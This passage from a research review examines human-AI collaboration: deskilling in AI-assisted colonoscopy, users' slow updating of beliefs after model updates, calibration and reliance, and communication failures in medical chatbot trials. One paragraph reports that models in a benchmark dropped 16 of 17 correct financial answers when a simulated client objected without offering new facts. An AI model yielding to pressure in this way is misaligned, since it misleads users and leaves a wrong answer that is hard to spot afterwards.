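- Polyps under 5 mm did not count. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, so the missed growths may have been mostly small ones that the Norwegian measure would not have picked up.

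Other studies of colonoscopy are mostly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, and endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved faster. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal, although ordinary learning could hide a loss of skill even more easily over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies later, but they studied only six endoscopists. A temporary drop in vigilance among people who alternate between working with and without AI seems plausible, but a permanent loss of skill remains unproven. *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats the Polish finding as a signal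 that needs confirmation.

Both main studies measured how well people work without AI. Neither directly tested whether people can still catch the AI's errors, which is what matters for a joint decision. Suppose an AI is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and a reviewer who used to correct 30 of its 100 errors now corrects only 20. While the AI is running, the loss of skill lowers joint accuracy by one percentage point. If the AI is switched off or breaks down, the reviewer has to handle all 1,000 cases alone, and accuracy could fall by much more.

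Some skills may be safe to lose. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade tells a conference that he once worried colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. The same may hold for skills lost to AI, but only if AI systems also become good at handling their own failures. Until they do, hospitals need people who can manage when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Eric Poon of Duke Health told the same conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

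### Beliefs about what the AI can do

People who work with an AI for long enough learn where it tends to go wrong. This is useful knowledge, but an update can make it false overnight. Imagine a clerk who uses an AI to read forms, half of them typed and half handwritten. The clerk has learned that the AI is excellent on typed forms and poor on handwritten ones, so they accept its reading of the typed forms and read the handwritten ones themselves. Then the supplier releases a new version:

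| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on typed forms | 98% | 88% |
| AI's accuracy on handwritten forms | 62% | 96% |
| AI alone, all forms | 80% | 92% |
| Clerk's own accuracy on handwritten forms | 85% | 85% |
| Joint accuracy if the clerk keeps the same habits | 91.5% | 86.5% |

The AI has improved by 12 points, but the clerk's work has become 5 points less accurate. The clerk's habits made the work 11.5 points more accurate than the old version alone, but the same habits now make it 5.5 points less accurate than the new version alone.

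To see why, let *p* be the share of cases in which the person accepts the AI's answer, *a*₁ the AI's accuracy on those cases, and *h* the person's accuracy on the rest. Then:

joint accuracy = *p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *h*

If the person's habits don't change, an update affects the result only through *a*₁. Improvements on cases the person handles alone are wasted, while new errors on cases they no longer check reach the final decision. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) described how an update that makes a model more accurate can make the people working with it less accurate. An organisation that tests only the AI before installing a new version would miss this problem.

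The clerk could relearn the AI's weaknesses from experience, but this takes longer than one might expect. A standard way to model such learning treats past experience as *S* cases, of which a share *p*₀ were right. After *c* more right answers and *f* more wrong ones, the person should expect the AI to be right with probability:

(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Suppose the clerk has seen the old version read 200 typed forms, 196 of them correctly, and the new version then reads 100 more, 88 of them correctly. Nobody has told the clerk that the AI changed, so they reasonably combine the results of both versions and estimate its accuracy at 284/300, or about 95%, when it is now 88%. The more experience they had with the old version, the longer this error lasts. The calculation also assumes that they discover every mistake, which is unlikely for forms they no longer check.

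Real people seem to learn more slowly than this formula implies. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work on three tasks with what they were told was a single AI. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about images. After each of the ten questions in a task, participants saw the correct answer and rated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

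On average, participants adjusted their ratings in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. At that rate, the clerk would still put the new version's accuracy at about 96% after 100 forms. These beliefs affected how people used the AI, since those who thought it more accurate handed it more of the questions.

Participants also carried their impressions from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task rating the AI 10 points higher began the next one rating it about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since a person who knows nothing about a new task can reasonably take the AI's record on other tasks as weak evidence of its general quality. Still, the habit is risky with a chatbot that is very good at some tasks and poor at others, and an update can change which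 tasks it does well.

In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the ratings did not change after feedback. When people did change a rating, they moved it almost as far as the formula prescribes. So the typical participant usually made no adjustment and occasionally made a nearly full one, although the average looks like a small adjustment each time.

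Participants who never moved their rating in all 30 questions finished about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else. The two groups had started about equally far off, and the AI's results had differed from both groups' ratings by about the same amount. The method may explain some of this stubbornness, because people asked to move a slider 30 times may not bother to record a small change of mind.

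Telling people about an update and showing them the new version at work does not always solve the problem. In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people trained an AI agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a simple computer game by correcting its moves. The system then replaced the agent with a version that fitted their corrections better. The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse. Most participants then watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep.

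When the new version was worse overall, participants who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who watched both on a board where the two versions' scores differed most were right 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so they had little sense of how useful the demonstrations were.

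Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result to people's tendency to assume that feedback always helps. Alternatively, participants may have judged correctly what they saw. The new version fitted the corrections people had made on that board, so it may well have played better there and worse elsewhere. Someone who tries out an updated AI on a few familiar cases could be misled in the same way.

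## What happens when people misjudge their own ability?

People who overrate their own ability tend to reject advice they need, and people who underrate it tend to give up right answers. In a large experiment, people who judged their own accuracy well gained more from an AI than equally accurate people who judged it badly. A study of radiologists provides weaker evidence of a similar pattern. Using an AI can also make people too confident in their final answer, though press reports have overstated some of the evidence for this.

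### Why accuracy is not enough

To decide whether to follow an AI, a person has to compare how likely it is to be right with how likely they are to be right themselves. They can get either side of this comparison wrong. Imagine two loan officers, Ana and Ben, who each judge 100 applications and get 70 right. Both feel sure of 50 answers and unsure of the other 50. An AI is right 80% of the time, whichever applications it judges, and both officers follow it only when they feel unsure:

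| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right when sure (50 cases) | 45 | 35 |
| Right when unsure (50 cases) | 25 | 35 |
| Right in total, without AI | 70 | 70 |
| Right in total, following the AI when unsure | 85 | 75 |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate without the AI, but with its help Ana does better than the AI alone and Ben does worse. If Ben were better calibrated, and knew that even the answers that feel certain are right only 70% of the time, Ben would follow the AI in every case and get 80 right. Ana gets five more than that by knowing *which* answers are weak, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

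Poor calibration does damage only when the AI's accuracy lies between how good the person is and how good they think they are. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person is right 75% of the time on questions like it. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they should follow any AI that is right more often than that. The table shows what they do instead if they misjudge themselves, and how much accuracy it costs them:

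| The person thinks they are right | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | Follows the AI, loses 15 points | Follows the AI | Follows the AI |
| 75% of the time (correct) | Keeps own answer | Follows the AI | Follows the AI |
| 90% of the time | Keeps own answer | Keeps own answer, loses 5 points | Follows the AI |

Underconfidence therefore leads to over-reliance, mainly on weak AIs, and overconfidence leads to under-reliance, mainly on strong ones. Overconfidence can do harm even when the AI is very accurate. Someone who feels 99% sure will overrule an AI that is right 98% of the time. If they are right only 75% of the time when they feel that sure, their accuracy on those cases will be 23 percentage points lower than the AI's.

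### Guessing ages from photographs

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested whether calibration matters among people of equal skill. They showed 732 American adults 160 photographs and asked how likely it was that each person pictured was over 21. Half the people pictured were 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, so each answer showed both their judgement and their confidence. An answer of 20, for example, meant 80% confidence that the person was under 21.

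The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. They told this group that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best, and never told anyone which answers were right. They used the photographs without AI estimates to measure each participant's accuracy and calibration, which they defined as the gap between the participant's average confidence and the share of photographs they judged correctly. When working alone, 79.5% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

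The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points on average, from 65.5%. It helped the least accurate people most, but at any given level of accuracy, people who were better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 1.4 points more. The published estimates imply the following gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait:

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
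| Less accurate without AI | +7.0 points | +9.7 points |
| More accurate without AI | +2.7 points | +5.4 points |

People who were bad at the task and knew it benefited most from the AI. As expected, more confident participants did worse on photographs the AI judged correctly, while less confident participants did worse on those it got wrong. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of participants who saw its estimates would have done better by copying them.

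A noisy measure of skill could produce a false result, because the calibration score might reflect skill that the accuracy score missed. But calibration did not predict accuracy among the 239 people who never saw the AI, as it should have if this were the explanation. The result also held after the researchers adjusted for scores on a reasoning test. Still, nobody can assign calibration at random, so another trait, such as carefulness, may explain part of the difference.

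Caplin and colleagues then estimated what would happen if everyone's confidence matched their accuracy exactly. They measured inequality by the interquartile range, which here is the gap in predicted accuracy between someone who does better than three quarters of participants and someone who does better than only one quarter:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants as they were | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
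| Everyone perfectly calibrated | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

The AI reduced the gap by 34%, and would have reduced it by 61% if people had been perfectly calibrated. Without AI, calibration makes almost no difference, because there is no advice to accept or reject. With AI, the least accurate people have the most to gain, and they are also among the worst calibrated. Their poor calibration is partly arithmetic. If two people are both 75% confident on average, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, the less accurate one is more overconfident.

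The 61% is a projection from a statistical model. The experiment did not try to improve anyone's calibration, although Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved it. Even good training would probably leave some of the 10.6-point gap, so the real reduction in inequality would be smaller than projected.

### Do the results hold for professionals?

Guessing ages takes no special training, and participants had little at stake. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) looked for the same pattern in data from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. Martin turned the 227 radiologists' probabilities into yes-or-no judgements on 15 questions, such as whether the patient had a broken rib, and checked them against those of the experiment's specialist panel. By this measure, average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

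Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 0.49 points more from the AI (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93), which is about as large as the AI's entire average benefit. Martin measured each radiologist's accuracy and calibration on patients other than the one in question, so that an unusually bad reading would not distort both sides of the comparison.

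This is weaker evidence than the original experiment. Martin did not register the analysis in advance and also co-wrote the photograph study. The estimate points in the same direction in all 15 of the paper's alternative analyses but is not statistically significant in nine. Some of those nine use much smaller samples. Others use the full sample with a different measure of calibration, or give every radiologist equal weight.

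Calibration alone also did not predict which radiologists would gain from the AI. The association appeared only when Martin compared radiologists of similar accuracy. The published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between calibration and accuracy, so accurate radiologists were usually well calibrated too. But they also had less to gain from the AI, and the two effects cancelled out. The effects of such closely linked traits are hard to separate.

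### People who overrate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied what people do when an AI disagrees with them. They gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with four possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's and could then switch. After six questions, of which the AI got four right, participants estimated how many of their own final answers were correct.

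| | Underestimated their score | Judged it accurately | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Ended up right when only the AI was right at first | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Ended up right when only they were right at first | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The 101 people who overestimated their score used the AI's help least, although they needed it most. For about half of the participants, the researchers highlighted the passages that had most influenced the AI's answer. This made no measurable difference to accuracy or reliance, even among people who overrated themselves. A highlighted passage may help someone understand the AI's answer, but it doesn't show them how often they are wrong themselves.

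The table probably exaggerates the harm, because He and colleagues used the same six questions to classify people and to measure their accuracy. Suppose everyone guessed that they had four right. Anyone who had three or fewer right would count as an overestimator, and anyone with five or six as an underestimator. The overestimators would then be less accurate even if self-judgement had no effect. Following the AI would also have raised most people's scores, making them less likely to count as overestimators. This may be why the underestimators did better than people who judged themselves accurately. Caplin and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring calibration and the benefit of AI on different photographs.

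### Confidence that comes from the AI

Seeing an AI's answer can itself make people more confident, so they may not have been overconfident beforehand. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

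In one of the five experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and only 3% when they could consult it. Across all the groups with no money at stake, AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only one experiment asked about confidence, and there it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Another shows what took the place of "I don't know":

| Share of all questions (no money at stake) | Without AI | With AI |
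|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 11% |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% |

Some of the extra wrong answers came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and others from people who would otherwise have been right. In a workplace, someone who admits to not knowing can pass the case to a colleague, whereas a confident wrong answer may be acted on immediately.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants in the same experiment earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI declined 8% of questions and got 16% right, while those without AI declined 41%. The effect was much the same in a further experiment where the AI's answer appeared whether or not people asked for it.

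Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI cannot have been sensible delegation, since the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that, so deferring may have been reasonable, as it was for the physicians in the heart-sound trial. In the researchers' checks, some newer models often answered most of these questions correctly. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, that would often be an improvement.

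A high confidence rating in such an experiment may also just reflect trust in the AI. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people separately about their confidence in themselves and in the AI. In their first experiment, 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could ask for an AI's plan. People who were more confident in their own planning asked for the AI's plan less often, and copied less of it when they did.

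In the second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to plan two events with or without seeing the AI's plan. Seeing it raised people's confidence in the AI. The researchers report that it also raised self-confidence, but by their estimates it did so mainly for people who had begun unsure, while those who began with average self-confidence ended up equally confident either way. The effect did not carry over to a later event that everyone planned alone.

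The AI's plans also made people less likely to notice missing steps. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each plan. People who saw the AI's plan wrote more complete plans overall, but they included 17.9% of the missing steps, compared with 24.7% for people who worked alone. Confidence can therefore lead to opposite errors. Self-confidence before the advice arrives discourages people from using it, which raises *u*, and confidence in the AI's answer afterwards may discourage them from checking it, which raises *o*.

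### Do ChatGPT users overestimate their results?

They do, but so do people who work without AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. On average they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5 right. The title of the press release, Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, implies that AI was the cause. However, a second study included a group without AI, and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately:

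| Average out of 20 | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Right answers they thought they had | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Mistakes | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Mistakes they thought they had made | 2.9 | 6.4 |

People overestimated their scores by nearly four questions whether or not they used AI. But the AI users made fewer mistakes, so they underestimated their mistakes by a larger proportion. They thought they had made only 43% as many mistakes as they actually had, compared with 62% for people without AI. This proportion may matter more than the raw gap to someone deciding whether their work needs another check.

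The ChatGPT users were also poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the first study, their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. In this respect they resembled Ben more than Ana. 59% said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reported that the most AI-literate users were the most overconfident. This claim is based on a correlation of 0.21 between technical understanding of AI and overestimation, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Two other aspects of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant relationship with overestimation. Participants rated their own literacy, so the correlation may partly reflect a tendency for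 people who rate their knowledge highly to rate their test results highly too.

People can also misjudge how much they gain from using an AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants. People expected an AI chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5 seconds. They also used it more often than they had predicted. Employers who ask staff how much they rely on AI, or how much time it saves them, may therefore get misleading answers.

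## What happens when the person communicates badly with the AI or with other people?

When people describe a problem to an AI in their own words, they often leave out facts it needs, and they often miss the right answer when the AI gives it. In a trial with 1,298 members of the public, people who asked an LLM about a medical scenario named fewer relevant conditions than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. The same LLMs nearly always named at least one relevant condition when they were given the full scenario. In another study, however, people gained a great deal from conversing with an AI. Much less is known about people who act as intermediaries between an AI and someone else, such as a clinician who passes on its advice.

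### From a full description to a final answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave British adults one or two medical scenarios each, from a set of ten. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

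The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. They also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to each model.

| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
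| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario and in 68.6% in conversations with participants. Half or more of the participants whose conversation contained a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than participants who used a model, which implies that roughly 45% of the control group did so. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that a patient should not miss.

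A better model would have helped these participants very little if they had communicated in the same way. Suppose the same proportion of right answers survived each step. A model that was right every time would have raised the final figure from about 34.5% to about 36%. If participants had described everything, it would have reached about 48%, close to the control group. If they had kept every relevant condition the model mentioned, it would have reached 68.6%. (In practice the steps affect each other, since a model with more facts would probably suggest fewer wrong conditions, and the right one would be easier to spot.)

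To see what went wrong in the first step, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could say. One participant apparently held back facts on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against them.

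People without medical training can't easily tell which details matter. The physicians in earlier trials did about as well when they summarised a case as when they pasted in the whole case, perhaps because a physician's summary keeps the important findings.

The second step failed because participants saw right and wrong suggestions side by side and had no good way to tell them apart. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. Leaving out a correct suggestion is under-reliance, but it is very different from a senior professional's refusal to take advice. Two participants seem to have judged the model as they would judge a person, and one of them said it "seemed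 pretty confident".

The scoring may exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as right if it contained at least one relevant condition, which rewards long lists. Someone who copied down everything the model suggested would have scored about 69% without understanding any of it. But list length cannot affect the choice of what to do, and there too the models did better alone. They chose the best course of action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. (For Llama 3, this difference could be due to chance.)

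### The models' share of the blame

Some of these conversations would have gone wrong however well the participant communicated. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two of the transcripts, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, it wrote mostly about a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Participants sometimes noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

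The models also left participants to decide what to mention, which a doctor would not do. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that physicians often began their replies to patients' written queries with a series of questions. Chatbots mostly listed possible explanations, with an occasional question in between, and their replies were harder to read.

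The 94.9%, like the AI-alone scores in the physician trials, comes from cases that doctors had written up. A patient at home has no such description and would otherwise use a search engine, so the comparison with the control group is more useful. The 94.9% still shows that the models' medical knowledge was not what held participants back.

### Do newer models cope better with missing information?

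The three models in the trial are now old, as participants used them between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that real users would benefit as much. More medical knowledge would add little, because the models could already answer correctly in 95% of cases. A newer model could help by asking for missing facts, saying when it has too few, and making its best answer easier to pick out.

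Most of the 2026 research on this uses simulated users, which are LLMs instructed to play a patient or a client. Bean and colleagues also tried this method, and their simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. The simulated patients also mostly had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did. So simulations can show how a model responds when a user leaves something out, but they are a poor guide to how often real people do so or what happens to them afterwards.

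*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including three from the GPT-6 family, with simulated users who brought the same problem but behaved differently. In the medical cases, the score measured how fully the model covered what a consultation should ask about. All 20 models covered more with an open, well-informed patient than with a guarded novice who was short of time. The average gap was 7 points, and for GPT-6 Sol it was nearly 12. The models also learned fewer facts about the novice's case, a gap of 16 points. The two patients differed in several ways, so it is unclear whether reticence, haste or ignorance mattered most.

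GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for fulfilling the wishes its simulated patients expressed, but it covered only 41% of what it should have asked about. No model averaged more than about 62% on coverage. If a patient in a hurry wants a short consultation and the model keeps it short, it may miss the decisive fact.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first vague message and a description that a clinician could act on. Doctors close much of this gap by taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors had reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients after only reading the referral letter and taking the history.

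Researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four scripted patients whose first messages sounded harmless or said very little. One patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which suggests a medical emergency. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers told the models to ask questions first, none of the 12 first replies did this.

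The instruction changed the order of the conversation but did not reliably bring out the decisive fact. In further runs, a simulated patient disclosed medical facts only when the model asked about them. Before the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, as scripted, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. All the models recognised the danger after that. They did better with a patient whose sore calf could have been a blood clot, and learned about the long car journey beforehand in all six conversations. The study ran each of its four cases only once, so it shows that this failure occurs in 2026 models, but not how common it is.

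When a user leaves out information, a model can still avoid harm by pointing out the gap. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies. One thought 52% handled the gap appropriately, for example by asking a question or expressing uncertainty, and the other thought 70% did. In the rest, the models answered as if nothing was missing. AI judges were more lenient and approved 76% on average. Many of the deletions removed nothing essential, but the clinicians did not rate the replies any higher when important medical facts were missing.

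Models also differ in what they do with an incomplete description. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave three recent models the same 200 descriptions, made from 50 synthetic cases. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a clinician, and at least two of them chose differently for 137 of the descriptions. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases when a quarter of the evidence was hidden. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another fact in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence. A patient who leaves something out may therefore get a hasty diagnosis from one model and an unnecessary question from another.

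Users can also mislead a model by how they present the facts. Hua and colleagues describe a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which some versions of a case included friends or family playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a different recommendation nearly twelvefold, though the confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6. The change was usually towards less urgent care. The same test found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure is less reliable than it sounds. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that it comes from 64 answers to variations on only four cases.

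A user can even talk a model out of a right answer. On one financial question in *PersonaChatBench*, a simulated client objected to the recommendation without offering new facts. The models withdrew 16 of the 17 answers that had matched the experts' preferred one. Another recommendation might also have been defensible, so some withdrawals may not have been mistakes. But this kind of override is hard to detect afterwards because the AI and the user agree by the end of the conversation.

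### Do real people tell a chatbot less?

A person may communicate badly with an AI from the first message. In an experiment described in the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a chatbot would read their reports, and others believed a doctor would. The reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgent the case was. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for the doctor. The difference in quality also appeared among people who had the symptoms at the time.

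A difference of 27 characters is only about five words, and a good follow-up question could easily make up for it. The researchers suggest that people expect a machine to miss what is particular about their case, or they doubt its ability, or they worry about their privacy. A better model would not remove these worries unless people believed it was better.

There is also evidence that people disclose more to machines. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* summarises studies, mostly outside medical AI, in which people who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged and more willing to share private information. Both effects could be real. Someone might tell a chatbot about their drinking more readily than they would tell a doctor, but describe a headache to it in less detail.

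None of these studies can replace a trial in which real people use a current model. But the simulations show that recent models still sometimes fail to ask for what they need, so the age of the models in Bean and colleagues' trial is not a good enough reason to dismiss it.

### Is working with an AI a separate skill?

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found a much happier result with one of the same models. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also did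 better than GPT-4o alone. (A 2025 version of the paper gave larger gains, of 29 and 23 points.)

Participants improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than those who worked alone. A conversation lets people question a doubtful step or give the AI a hint, which may be why it can help correct a wrong answer when one-way advice cannot.

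Riedl and Weidmann then asked whether people who do well alone also do well with an AI. They estimated each participant's ability to work alone and ability to work with the AI. A model that treated these as separate abilities predicted people's answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, or 0.64 among participants who had answered more questions alone and whose solo ability was therefore easier to measure. Even at 0.64, solo ability leaves much of the variation in joint performance unexplained. An employer who assigns the best unaided workers to use an AI will often choose well, but will miss some people who would have done better with the AI.

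They also tested whether people work better with an AI if they are good at theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows and wants. This ability predicts how well people work in human teams. They had LLMs score each participant's messages for signs of it, such as tailoring a request to the information the AI would and wouldn't have. People with higher scores did better with the AI and got better replies from it. Their advantage when working alone was smaller and could have been due to chance. How well someone did alone did not predict the quality of the AI's replies.

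The effect is modest, with a correlation of 0.22 between theory of mind and skill at working with the AI (apart from solo ability). The theory-of-mind scores also come from people's messages, so they may partly measure how well someone writes a request, whether or not they thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann reduced this problem by scoring each person on their messages about *other* questions and by adjusting for the messages' length and readability. They also found that the same person got better replies on questions where they took more account of the AI than usual, which a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots cannot explain. Still, they say their data cannot establish cause and effect. Individual human raters also agreed poorly when they scored the messages, so an employer would struggle to spot the skill from reading them.

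GPT-4o appears in both studies, so its age cannot explain why Riedl and Weidmann's participants gained so much and Bean and colleagues' did not. The tasks offer several likelier reasons:

- A multiple-choice question contains everything needed to answer it, and the user can copy it out in full. In the medical trial, people had to pick the important facts out of a longer story with details about the patient's life.
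- People can often check a step in a calculation for themselves. Few members of the public can check a diagnosis.
- Someone who recognises the right option only has to select it. Participants in the medical trial had to write their own list, which gave them another chance to leave the right answer out.
- Riedl and Weidmann compared people using AI with people working alone, while Bean and colleagues' control group could search the internet.

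No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The features suggest that an AI that helps people with self-contained problems may help them much less when they first have to work out what the problem is.

Even in Riedl and Weidmann's data, people working with AI sometimes got questions wrong that they would have got right alone. This happened on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama. With GPT-4o, most of these errors came despite correct advice. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors may therefore come from the conversation.

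### When a person gathers the facts

The person talking to the AI is often not the person who has the facts. A nurse may question a patient and type the answers into a diagnostic system, and a remote agent may answer a driverless car's question about the road. If they ask the wrong thing or report it badly, the AI works from inaccurate information. Few studies have measured this, but a field experiment on job interviews compared how well people and an AI gather information.

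*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI that spoke to them, or a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. A human recruiter always made the decision, using the interview and a standardised test. In the AI interviews, the AI collected the information and the person judged it, which reversed the usual division of labour.

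Of every 1,000 applicants, about 97 received an offer after an AI interview and 87 after a human one. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

More offers do not by themselves prove that the AI gathered better information. Recruiters reviewed both their own interviews and the AI's, and they may have been more generous to applicants they had not met. They did give AI-interviewed applicants higher scores. But if generosity were the whole explanation, the extra hires should have been weaker and more likely to leave. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also found no drop in the productivity of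 the people hired.

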